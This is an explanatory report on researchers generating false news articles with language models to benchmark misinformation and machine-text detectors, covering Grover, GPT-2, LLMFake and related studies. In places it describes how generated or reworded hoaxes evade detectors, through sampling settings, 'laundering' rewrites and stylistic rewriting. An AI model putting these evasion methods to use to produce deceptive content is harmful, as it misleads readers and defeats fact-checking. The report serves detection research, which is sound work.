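# Generated False News as a Test of Misinformation Detectors: Methods, Results and Limits

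## Why researchers generate false news on purpose

A misinformation detector is a program that labels a text either as false or as machine-written. Platforms and fact-checkers want such programs because people post far more than anyone can check by hand. To test a detector, researchers need texts whose correct labels they already know. Since 2019, many have produced false news articles for this purpose with a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another. They mix these articles with real ones and count how many of the false ones the detector catches. The model that writes the articles is called the generator, and a fixed test set of this kind is called a synthetic benchmark.

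Researchers generate false news because real examples are scarce. People who run a covert campaign hide their part in it, so outsiders rarely know for certain which posts belong to the campaign or which of those a machine wrote. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a study of the messaging service Telegram, point out that researchers usually rely on the platforms' own decisions to remove or suspend accounts. Lists of these decisions are incomplete and biased towards what the platforms already know how to find, so a detector that does well on them may only have relearned the platforms' old rules. Telegram publishes no such list. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, add that platforms restrict access to their data and that the important signals may become clear only after a campaign has run its course. Harm is hard to measure for similar reasons. Inside Privacy's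 *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an international assessment that found little evidence so far of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale, but cautioned that evidence is hard to gather because such content is hard to detect.

Generating false news makes it easier to label. Researchers have asked for a false article and know which model wrote it, so they can label both its accuracy and its source, provided the model followed their instructions.

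In this report, misinformation means false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it, as it does in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey of the field by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026). Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Text doesn't reliably reveal motive. A hoaxer and a worried parent may post the same sentence, and a detector that has only the text cannot tell them apart. An article that a researcher generates but does not spread only imitates disinformation.

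### What the articles are for

Some researchers want to know what a malicious user could produce with a language model. In 2019, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI reported that the models could produce synthetic propaganda for these ideologies. Work of this kind often involves human readers too. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) presents a tool that records the model, style, format and randomness setting used for each generated news item, so that when readers misjudge an item, researchers can look for the setting responsible.

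Other researchers generate articles to test detectors. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) generated 6,798 for *Many Ways to Be Fake*. They argue that older collections consist mostly of entirely false stories, whereas a person working with a model is more likely to mix a false claim with accurate ones. A detector can score well on the older material and still miss these mixed-truth articles.

Generated news can also serve as training data. Experts need a lot of time to label real articles, the labels become outdated as new rumours replace old ones, and legitimate news far outnumbers false news, which skews what a detector learns. Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, had a small open model extract the facts from real articles and tweets about vaccination, change some of them, and rewrite the texts to match. This gave them 338 synthetic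 articles and 481 synthetic tweets, and their detectors improved when synthetic texts made up a small share of the training data. The quality of these texts is uncertain because the researchers checked only a handful by hand, and one published example credits its coronavirus figures to the "Office of the Tax Collector". A detector trained on many such articles might learn to spot absurd attributions, which skilled writers of false news would avoid.

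A result that holds for one of these purposes may not hold for the others, even when the articles are the same. If a model refuses to write a false article, the refusal is a finding for someone studying misuse but only a gap to fill for someone building a test set. An article that nobody would believe is useless for measuring persuasion, yet it may do no harm in a training set that needs variety.

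### Who wrote it, and is it true?

Provenance detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text, while veracity detection is the task of deciding whether what the text says is true. If a local newspaper has a language model turn the minutes of a council meeting into a short report, and every name and figure is right, a provenance detector should flag the report but a veracity detector should not. A hoax written by a person should be flagged only by the veracity detector.

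Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Speculation*, ran two provenance detectors together on a collection of English news articles about US elections. GPT-4 had labelled each article real or fake, and people had reviewed the labels. The detectors identified 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones as machine-written. Using machine authorship as a sign of falsehood in this collection would therefore have missed nearly all the fake articles and wrongly flagged some real ones.

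It can still matter who or what wrote a text. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes campaigns that flood a discussion with posts in favour of one position, so that readers mistake the volume for popular support. The posts may be opinions, which a fact-checker cannot refute, and the deception is the pretence that many people wrote them. However, the boundary of "machine-written" is unclear. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, note that most definitions are broad enough to include translation and paraphrase, so an original paper may count as machine-written if the scientist had a model polish its English.

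### How detectors work

Most detectors belong to one of four families.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Its developers turn each text into numbers, by counting words or passing the text through a neural network, and adjust the program until its output matches the labels. The classifier then gives each new text a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a text is flagged. The same method serves either task, depending on the labels. Wang and colleagues trace veracity classifiers from early systems that relied on vocabulary and sentiment, through neural networks that also used readers' comments, to detectors built on language models. They all share the weakness of learning whatever separates the two sets of examples, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

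Methods based on token probabilities do not need a large set of labelled texts. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Generators tend to choose tokens that a model rates as likely, while people more often choose unlikely ones. The simplest method averages the logarithm of the probability of each token given the ones before it, and a high average suggests that a machine wrote the text. DetectGPT, from 2023, refines this by making many small changes to a passage and checking whether the original was more probable than the altered versions, as machine text usually is. These methods test only whether a machine wrote a text, not whether it is true, because a model can also assign a high probability to a well-known falsehood.

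The third approach is to ask a chat model to judge the text. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark of claims about news events, has models label each claim real, fake or ambiguous. This approach takes no special training, and the model can also give its reasons. But a model without access to outside sources can rely only on what it learned in training, which is little help with very recent news. Wei and colleagues also warn that a fluent but invalid explanation can sway the model.

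Some fact-checking systems retrieve evidence that the chat model lacks. A typical one splits an article into claims, searches the web or a database for each, decides whether the results support the claim, contradict it or are irrelevant, and combines these decisions into a verdict. Such a system can handle events missing from its language model's training data, but it is slower and more expensive. It also depends on its sources, so if someone has planted false documents where the search will find them, the verdict may be wrong even if every later step works as designed.

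### How to read the scores

Researchers evaluate detectors with several measures that are easy to confuse. The table shows a hypothetical test of a veracity detector on 100 articles.

| Invented counts | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False articles | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Accurate articles | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

- Accuracy is the share of all articles with the right label: (30 + 54) / 100 = 84%.
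- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of the false articles that the detector flags: 30 / 40 = 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of the accurate articles that it flags by mistake: 6 / 60 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged articles that really are false: 30 / 36, or about 83%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 79%. It is low if either of the two is low.

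For a provenance detector the sums are the same, with machine-written articles in the first row and human-written ones in the second.

Accuracy is the figure that most often misleads. A program that never flagged anything would score 60% on this test, because 60 of the 100 articles are accurate, but its recall would be zero. Geng and Poibeau similarly object that an accuracy of 85% does not show how many of the errors are missed machine texts and how many are human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. F1 is also incomplete, because its formula omits the 54 accurate articles that the detector correctly left unflagged. Some researchers therefore compute F1 once with the false articles as the target and once with the accurate ones, and report the average, called macro-F1.

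All these figures depend on where the developers set the threshold. If they lower it, the detector catches more false articles but also flags more of the accurate ones. AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen false article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen accurate one (a tie counts as half). The invented test contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs, so if the false article had the higher score in 2,160 of them, the AUC would be 0.9. Pure guessing gives 0.5. Geng and Poibeau cite a provenance detector called Binoculars, whose AUC was at least 0.88 on text from several models but 0.55 on text from Anthropic's Claude. A detector with a good AUC may still be unfit for use, because anyone who deploys it must pick a single threshold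 and may be able to tolerate only a tiny false positive rate.

### From GPT-2 to the benchmarks of 2026

Public worry about machine-written news became serious in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2. The model could continue a given opening with a page or more of coherent prose, and OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full version. *Better language models* listed misleading news articles first among the possible abuses, followed by impersonation, fake social media content and spam. OpenAI released the model in stages, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to the company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals allowed time to analyse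 risks and benefits as the models grew.

The tests in those intervals set a pattern for later work. OpenAI reported in August that, in a study by Cornell University researchers, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better samples from the model's output, as an operation might, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. By November the Cornell group had found that the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also trained a classifier that detected about 95% of the full model's output, but judged it too weak to use on its own. In August it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.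 The company had seen no strong evidence of actual abuse. Other groups had joined in by then, including the one that built Grover, a model designed both to write false news and to detect it.

After OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, anyone able to type a request could have an article written. Macko and colleagues use ChatGPT's release as the dividing line when they look for machine-written text in collections of real posts. Detection methods multiplied in 2023, and later test sets came closer to what researchers supposed a real operator would do. Because earlier work had largely neglected social media posts, *When Detection Fails*, from June 2025, came with 505,159 generated texts in that style, some of them from models fine-tuned on human writing. Wang and colleagues published their articles in April 2026, and in October Antonakaki and Ioannidis went beyond single texts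 and inserted whole machine-written campaigns into real Telegram data.

The size of the literature depends on what one counts. Wei and colleagues cite around 250 works in their survey of July 2026, many of them on related problems such as attacks on the evidence that fact-checking systems retrieve. Among these works, studies of misuse grew rapidly after 2023 and studies of defence after 2024, while fewer treat the language models inside detectors as targets. *Generative AI and misinformation* (Park and Nan, 2026), which reviews only empirical studies, covers 24. Test material is scarcer still. Wei and colleagues' selection of datasets has 18 entries for human-made content and 12 for machine-made content, and about half of the 12 are for checking the facts in a model's ordinary answers, not for studying deliberate falsehood. None of the 12 includes readers' comments or a record of how an item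 spread.

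## Machine-written or false: what two 2019 experiments tested

In June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington released Grover, a language model that could both write false news and detect it. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported that Grover could tell its own articles from human-written ones with about 92% accuracy. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) then tested whether Grover's detector could tell true machine-written sentences from false ones. It scored 71%, and when they altered only two negations in a newspaper article, it did little better than chance. These percentages are out of date, since both teams worked with models that are tiny by present standards, but people still confuse detecting machine-written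 text with detecting false text.

### The adversary and the verifier

Following a practice from computer security, Zellers and colleagues began with a threat model, a stated assumption about who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The attacker in their model publishes news articles containing deliberate falsehoods, either to earn advertising money from clicks or to spread propaganda. Both aims require control over the subject, because an article on a random topic would serve neither. The articles must also look real to readers and to the verifier, which is meant to sort real news from fake.

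The verifier has an unlimited supply of real news but only a few articles from any one adversary. Zellers and colleagues based this imbalance on how platforms work. A platform can train a detector on stories from accounts it has blocked, but it has no such examples from a new account.

GPT-2 gave an adversary little control because it only continued the text the user typed. Grover treats an article as five fields (website domain, date, authors, headline and body) and can write any of them from the others. To train it, the researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups and had the model predict one group from the other. They sometimes left fields out so that the model would learn to handle missing ones. An adversary could supply a domain, date and headline and get a body in the style of that website. Grover could then generate an author and replace the headline with one that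 suited the body better.

The training articles came from 5,000 news sites and ran from December 2016 to March 2019. The largest version, Grover-Mega, had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the full GPT-2, and Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training it at $25,000. They wanted to show that a real adversary could afford such a model.

The researchers also had paid workers rate how convincing Grover's articles were. The workers rated 100 articles of each of four kinds: news written by people, propaganda written by people, and Grover's versions of both. Grover's news scored lower than the human-written news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human-written propaganda, with an average trustworthiness of 2.42 out of 3 against 2.19.

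This result is weaker than it sounds, because the workers rated whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a question about style. Nobody measured whether they believed the claims. One published pair consists of an article from the website Natural News that opposes water fluoridation and promotes colloidal silver mouthwash, and a Grover version in the style of the Huffington Post. Grover's text warns about a nonexistent "fluoride vaccine", but it reads like an ordinary health story. Some of the gain in trust may have come from the change to a more respectable house style.

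### What Grover caught

For the detection test, the researchers had Grover write new bodies for 10,000 news articles from April 2019, after Grover's training data ended. Another 10,000 articles from the same month served as the human-written set. The researchers trained the detector on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 of the rest. The two labels were "Human" and "Machine".

The detector was a copy of Grover with a small extra layer that assigned each article one of the two labels. It started from a slightly earlier snapshot of the training run that produced the generator. The researchers compared it with GPT-2; FastText, a simple program that counts short sequences of words; and BERT, a language model that reads a text in both directions at once and is better suited to classifying than to writing. They gave BERT extra training on news so that it would not do worse merely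 because the genre was unfamiliar.

The test had two forms. In the unpaired form, the detector received one article at a time and had to label it, as a platform would. In the paired form, it received a real article and a generated one with the same headline and other details, and only had to score the generated one as more likely to be machine-written. The paired form was much easier because the detector needed no threshold.

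On the unpaired test, Grover detected Grover-Mega's articles with 92% accuracy, while the paper's abstract reports 73% for the best of the other detectors. The researchers tested each combination of generator and detector using the writing settings that they had found made detection hardest.

Detection accuracy depended on the relative size of the generator and detector. It was around 90% when they were equally large, above 98% when the detector was larger, and below 81% when the generator was larger. An adversary with a bigger model than the platform's would therefore have had the advantage.

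Detection was also less accurate against a new adversary. In a further experiment, the detector had no information about the adversary's writing settings. With only 16 to 256 of the adversary's articles to train on, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to about 78% when the researchers added articles from a smaller version of Grover to the training set, and approached 92% only as the adversary's own articles replaced these. The 92% figure therefore depends on the defender having already collected thousands of articles from that attacker.

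A change of model could disrupt detection just as much. The Middlebury Institute centre that had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing tested Grover on the output without retraining the detector. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that Grover missed most of the generated text but flagged almost no human text. Grover might therefore still help investigators, because if it flags even one or two in a hundred posts from a network of accounts, they have some reason to suspect that the network uses a language model.

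In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers argued that if the best detector of a model's text is the model itself, a company that keeps its generator private also keeps the defence private. Zellers added that Grover flagged GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any. By then the team had shared Grover-Mega with more than 30 research groups. OpenAI accepted that release had benefits but replied that it also made misuse possible and that no defence was impenetrable.

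### Why a generator recognised its own text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampling method then chooses one. The straightforward method is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which occasionally produces an unlikely word. Grover was trained only on human writing, so it had not been trained to recover from its own odd choices. Zellers and colleagues measured Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article, which is higher where the model predicts the text less well. Articles that Grover-Mega had generated by random sampling had higher perplexity than human ones, and the gap widened as the articles went on.

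Most generators avoid this drift by cutting off the unlikely tokens. Grover used nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. At each step, this method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share *p*, and draws only from those. With *p* = 0.96, the least likely tokens, which together hold 4% of the probability, cannot be drawn.

People observe no such limit. Suppose that Grover's probabilities match human usage well, so that each token a person writes has a 96% chance of falling inside the permitted set. If the tokens are treated as independent, the chance that all *n* tokens of a human text fall inside is

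*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

A person writing 100 tokens will on average use four that Grover would have ruled out, whereas a Grover article contains none. If tokens are treated as independent, the probability that a person's text also contains none is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017, for 100 tokens and roughly one in 730 million for 500. The independence assumption is crude because rare words tend to cluster, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters for an article of normal length.

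To exploit the gap, a detector has to locate the cut-off. Grover's detector ranked words in nearly the same order as the generator, so it could detect that the tail was missing. Zellers and colleagues suggested that BERT did worse because it ranked words differently, which made the cut-off harder to locate. They also found that detection was hardest when *p* was between about 0.92 and 0.98. Above that range, odd words reappeared in the text, and below it, the missing vocabulary became too obvious. The tail would also be missing from a Grover report in which every fact was right.

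A generator is not always the best detector of its own text. The OpenAI classifier that caught about 95% of GPT-2's output used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that does not generate text and shares neither GPT-2's architecture nor its way of dividing text into tokens. A retrained RoBERTa consistently beat a retrained GPT-2 of the same capacity, which OpenAI described as partly contrary to Grover's result. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey of detectors, suggests this may be because RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of each position, while GPT-2 uses only the words before it.

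Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found further evidence that a detector can often work without resembling the generator, although resemblance helps. They ran the DetectGPT method with 23 models on text from 15 others. One of the smallest, with 125 million parameters, came within 0.07 AUC on average of what the generators achieved on their own text. On text from ChatGPT it reached an AUC of 0.81, while a model of the same family with 6.7 billion parameters reached only 0.58. Large models gave high scores mostly to text from models at least as large as themselves, while small models gave high scores to text from a wider range of models.

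### True and false sentences from the same model

Schuster and colleagues accepted that Grover could spot machine text, but objected to calling this fake news detection. Its labels were "human" and "machine", and in the test, all machine text counted as the work of an adversary. But software that completes or corrects people's sentences was already spreading in 2019, and an honest writer might well use the same model as a dishonest one.

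Schuster and colleagues examined stylometry, which classifies texts by features of their style. It had worked on human liars because people tend to write differently when they are deceiving someone. The researchers suspected that a language model's text would show no such difference, since a model produces true and false sentences in the same way. To test this, they needed a dataset in which a model had written both.

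For the first experiment, the researchers used CNN articles that came with questions about their content. Grover answered each question in a sentence placed at the end of the article. People then threw out the 29% of answers that made no sense and marked an answer false if it contained any false statement. The true answers represented a responsible user who keeps only a model's correct suggestions, and the false ones a malicious user of the same model who keeps only the incorrect suggestions. For example, in an article about Argentina's tax on grain exports, one question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. Grover named an opponent of the president, although the president had made the appeal. The researchers also deleted the sentence in the article that contained the right answer.

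The second dataset consisted of New York Times articles with some instances of "not" or "no" removed and the same number inserted elsewhere. GPT-2 selected the places where a negation would read most naturally. Because the total stayed the same, a detector could not identify the altered articles by counting negations. One article covered the confirmation hearing of Betsy DeVos, the nominee for US education secretary, who had suggested that some school officials should be allowed to carry guns to protect against grizzly bears. In the altered version, she suggested that they should not.

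In every test below, Schuster and colleagues retrained Grover's detector on examples of the attack before measuring it.

| Material | What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole texts | Human-written from GPT-2-written | 94% |
| New York Times articles, about 1% generated | Purely human from partly machine-written | 95% |
| Answers about CNN articles | Human-written true from Grover's false | 83% |
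| Answers about CNN articles | Grover's true from Grover's false | 71% |
| New York Times articles, 2 negations changed | Original from altered | 53% |
| The same, 6 changed | Original from altered | 65% |
| The same, 10 changed | Original from altered | 65% |

The detector was sensitive enough to find a single machine-written sentence in a long human article. But in the two tests on CNN answers, which differed only in who wrote the true answers, its accuracy was 12 points lower when a machine had written the true answers as well as the false ones.

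The 71% may overstate the detector's ability. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%, and a program that used only the length of the answer scored 56%, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. The detector scored 62% on false answers of up to ten words. It missed more than half of the altered articles even with ten negations changed.

Schuster and colleagues also tested human volunteers. One who saw only the text did about as well as the detector on the CNN answers, with an F1 of 0.68 against the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84. One person in each condition is weak evidence, but the direction of the difference is unsurprising because the text of an answer seldom contains what a reader needs to check it.

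The experiment has two weaknesses of its own. First, it concentrates on small falsehoods in otherwise accurate articles, much like the mixed-truth articles of 2026. Schuster and colleagues defended this choice by noting that liars usually stay close to the truth, and that Wikipedia's longest-lived hoax consisted largely of slightly altered facts. But a wholly invented article might give a detector more evidence. Second, some of the labels in the negation test are doubtful. When the researchers rechecked altered statements that human readers had taken for real, they found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. Passing the others was hardly an error, since they were still true. The study does establish that a detector's high score on provenance is no guide to its score on veracity, even on the same kind of text.

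Grover's creators, Zellers and colleagues, had already acknowledged much of this. They wrote that their detectors "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence", whereas people compare an article with what they know of the world. They wanted later detectors to use such knowledge too. They advised platforms to run Grover alongside programs aimed at human-written disinformation, and to keep people involved because the software might flag real news. On the project's web page, *Grover* (2019), they said the model was "not a panacea" and might do worse in practice.

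The disagreement was mainly about the conditions in which people would use the detector. Suppose that language models write 110 of the articles on a platform, 100 for hoaxers and 10 for honest publishers. A perfect provenance detector flags all 110, and 91% of the flagged articles are hoaxes. If honest publishers instead use models for 900 articles and hoaxers still use them for 100, the detector still flags every machine-written article, but only 10% of those are hoaxes. Zellers and colleagues could reasonably picture something like the first case in 2019, while Schuster and colleagues were preparing for the second.

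### Detectors that learned to distrust a style

The Grover test openly labelled articles by whether a machine wrote them, but a detector can also confuse machine-written with false when its labels are about truth. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed how this happens in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They started with two collections of human-written articles labelled true or false, one from the political fact-checking site PolitiFact and one from GossipCop, which covered celebrities. They then had ChatGPT write false articles to match the titles and descriptions of human-written false ones, which produced 97 political articles and 4,084 about celebrities. Su and colleagues trained ten detectors, based on BERT, RoBERTa and three similar models, to separate true news from false.

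The detectors caught nearly all of ChatGPT's false news but much less of the false news written by people. This seemed odd because people had worried that ChatGPT's would be especially hard to catch. The larger version of RoBERTa identified 99.9% of ChatGPT's false celebrity articles and 78% of the human-written ones. On the political articles, another detector caught 99% of ChatGPT's and only 30% of the human-written ones.

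Su and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to paraphrase true articles. The paraphrases scored 0.95 out of 1 on an automated measure of similarity in meaning, so the stories were essentially unchanged. RoBERTa labelled 24% of the paraphrased celebrity articles as true, compared with 81% of true articles in their original wording. The best of the ten detectors labelled 58% of those paraphrases as true. Most of the detectors had learned to associate ChatGPT's writing style with falsehood.

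This happened because every ChatGPT article in the training data was false and every true article was written by a person. A detector could call all ChatGPT text false without making a mistake on that part of its training data. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task itself. Su and colleagues found that ChatGPT's false articles differed from true human-written ones in many measurable stylistic features, and by more than false human-written articles did. When they removed some of these features from a simple classifier, it caught less of ChatGPT's false news and more of the human-written kind.

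The remedy was to add paraphrased true articles to the training set, so that machine style no longer indicated that an article was false. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 24% to 91% on paraphrased true celebrity news and from 78% to 84% on human-written false news. Nearly all the other detectors also improved on both. The networks had not changed, so the bias must have come largely from the choice of training examples.

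This is also a reason not to generalize the finding to all detectors. Su and colleagues point out that other training data might produce other biases, or none. They used one generator, and two of the researchers judged how natural the paraphrases sounded. Retraining may have removed one shortcut without teaching the detectors to check facts. The study's before-and-after comparison also covers only human-written false news and paraphrased true news, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detectors became worse at catching false news that ChatGPT invented.

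A detector biased against one style may also be too trusting of another, and a malicious user can have a model reword a human-written hoax. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) examines this kind of rewording. It also cites evidence that veracity detectors built on large language models perform poorly on false news they generated themselves. Grover performed best on its own text, but it was detecting authorship rather than falsehood.

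### Honest news written with models

Schuster and colleagues had to simulate their responsible user, but by the mid-2020s there were many real ones. In a late-2024 Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 UK journalists, reported by Press Gazette, 89% used some AI tool at least once a month. Most of this use was for transcription, translation or copy-editing, but 15% said they used AI to write the first draft of an article. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) examines the use of AI at Reuters, the BBC and The Guardian. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in the US, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check the news.

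The best measurements of published machine-written news come from US newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram, a commercial provenance detector, on 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 newspapers in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% of the articles as machine-written and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing. The share was highest for weather reports, at 28%, and was far higher at newspapers with a circulation under 100,000 than at larger ones. In a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

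These figures depend on the accuracy of Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. However, an independent test had found that Pangram wrongly flags about 0.08% of human texts, far too few to account for a rate of 9%. A rival detector gave the same result as Pangram for 88% of a sample of 1,000 articles.

Machine authorship is a weaker sign of falsehood when so much ordinary writing is done with machines, but Russell and colleagues also found the best evidence against ignoring it. They checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 it had labelled human-written. In the first group, 41% contained at least one hallucinated claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, compared with 5% in the second. An editor who can check only a few articles would do well to start with those labelled machine-written.

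Authorship is still a poor guide to whether an individual article contains a false claim. At those error rates, and leaving aside articles of mixed authorship, Pangram would label about 52 of 1,000 newspaper articles as machine-written, of which 21 would contain a false claim and 31 would not. It would label about 909 as human-written, of which about 45 would contain one. Most of the flagged articles would therefore have no such errors, and about two-thirds of the articles with errors would not be flagged. The samples are small, so the true numbers could differ a fair amount, but human-written news is so much more common that it can contain most of the errors even at a much lower error rate. As far as anyone can tell, these errors are also mostly mistakes, and a deliberate disinformation campaign might have a quite different mix of human and machine authors.

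The label is becoming harder to interpret. Of the newspaper articles in which Pangram detected AI, it labelled 43% as mixed, which doesn't show whether a model tidied a reporter's grammar or supplied the facts. Pangram labelled one story in the Calexico Chronicle, a local paper, as human-written although it contained a quotation that a model had apparently composed. Russell and colleagues think that somebody probably sent the quotation to the reporter, who may not have known that a model wrote it.

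## How false articles are made for a benchmark

The meaning of a detector's score depends on how researchers made the false articles. Su and colleagues, for example, removed most of their detectors' bias against ChatGPT's style just by changing the training examples. Methods differ in what researchers give the generator and what they ask it to write. The table applies the five main methods to a news item in which the council of a fictional town, Larkfield, votes 7 to 2 to open its library on Sundays from May.

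| Method | What the generator receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The topic "Larkfield library" | A report that builders found a Roman mosaic under the reading room |
| Expansion | The false claim that the library will close in May | A full report of the closure, with reasons and a made-up comment from the mayor |
| Rewriting | A resident's angry post claiming that the library will close | The same claim in calm newspaper prose |
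| Alteration | The accurate report of the vote | The same report, except that the council votes 7 to 2 against Sunday opening |
| Unintended error | A request for an accurate report of the vote | A mostly accurate report that puts the first Sunday opening in June |

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) gives an early taxonomy along similar lines, classifying machine-made misinformation by type (such as rumour or clickbait), subject, source, intent and kind of error. The sources are hallucination, in which a model produces false content without being asked to; arbitrary generation, in which the user lets the model choose the falsehood; and controllable generation, in which the user supplies a text or claim to work from. Wei and colleagues instead sort attacks on content by purpose: producing false text, tailoring it to an audience, disguising it from detectors,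 or corrupting other systems such as news recommendation. One method can serve several of these purposes, so knowing what went into the generator is more useful for judging a test.

### Starting from a topic or a claim

An article invented from a topic has no original, so a detector cannot identify it as an altered version of text it has already processed. To reject the mosaic story, it would need information about Larkfield or a way to estimate that the find is unlikely. But the researchers give up control over what is false. The model may write something dull or accidentally true, so somebody has to check the articles.

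Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in the 540 false claims they built for *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, a study of how misinformation spreads among AI agents. The claims range from highly plausible to impossible. Each states that a named thing belongs to some category, and the researchers made sure that nothing in the real world fits the statement. This design makes the labels certain but limits variety, because few political falsehoods take that form.

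In expansion, a model writes a full article around a claim that somebody has already checked. *Many Ways to Be Fake*, for example, took its claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. The test measures whether a detector still recognises a known falsehood in this longer form. It leaves out claims that fact-checkers never examined, and a detector that has memorised their verdicts may do well on it without being able to judge new claims. The label also covers only the original claim, since nobody has checked the details that the model added, such as a mayor's comment.

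### The same falsehood in different words

A detector may catch fewer machine-written hoaxes than human-written ones because the machine's style is more deceptive, or just because its stories are about harder subjects. To rule out the second explanation, Chen and Shu had models rework false articles that people had written. They used 270 political articles from PolitiFact, 231 celebrity stories from GossipCop and 86 items of COVID-19 misinformation from the CoAID collection. ChatGPT and six open models each paraphrased every article, rewrote it in a more convincing style, and wrote a new article from its opening sentences. This produced 12,327 texts, the largest part of the LLMFake dataset.

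Ten workers from a crowdsourcing site then judged a sample of ChatGPT's versions and of the human-written political articles, relying only on their own impressions. Chen and Shu also asked four language models to judge the texts, without training them for the task. The table gives the share of false items that people and GPT-4, the strongest of these models, identified as false. In these results, GPT-4 answered without first reasoning step by step.

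| Version of the falsehood | People, politics | GPT-4, politics | GPT-4, celebrities | GPT-4, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 40.7% | 48.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4% | 41.7% | 4.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 24.2% | 34.8% | 5.3% | 46.5% |
| Expanded by ChatGPT | 21.4% | 22.0% | 5.1% | 27.5% |

Paraphrasing made little difference to people, and four of the ten did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Rewriting and expansion made a large difference. The celebrity stories were an exception because GPT-4 missed nearly all of them in every version. GPT-4 caught more when it reasoned step by step, including 62.6% of the human-written political articles, but only 41.6% of the expanded ones.

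Keeping the meaning constant is a strong design because it leaves wording as the main explanation for any difference. If GPT-4 flags the angry Larkfield post but accepts the calm version, the change in style must be responsible, since both make the same claim. The design provides little evidence about new falsehoods, because every claim in the study had already circulated and been labelled by fact-checkers, and might have been in the detectors' training data. It also doesn't show whether a model that rewords old hoaxes well is better or worse than a person at inventing new ones.

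Some versions kept the original meaning better than others. The expanded articles kept only the opening of the original, and ChatGPT invented the rest, so their drop, the largest in the table, is also the hardest to interpret. As evidence that the meaning had survived, Chen and Shu converted the texts into numbers that represent their content and plotted them. The human and machine texts mostly overlapped, but two reports of opposite votes in Larkfield would probably overlap too. The human readers also saw different stories in different versions, to avoid showing them the same story twice.

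LLMFake also contains no accurate articles, so the percentages measure recall, and the study has no false positive rate. If readers trust anything written in newspaper prose, they will catch fewer rewritten hoaxes, but they will also wrongly reject fewer accurate reports. Su and colleagues found the opposite bias in the same year, but in detectors they had trained on labelled examples, unlike GPT-4 here. The percentages are now out of date, since models have improved a great deal since 2023.

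### Changing the facts in a true article

When researchers alter a true article, they know which fact they changed and can compare one kind of error with another. A test built this way leaves out false stories that aren't based on a true article. Some of the changes are also impossible to detect from the text alone. For example, nothing in the text of the Larkfield report shows which way the council actually voted.

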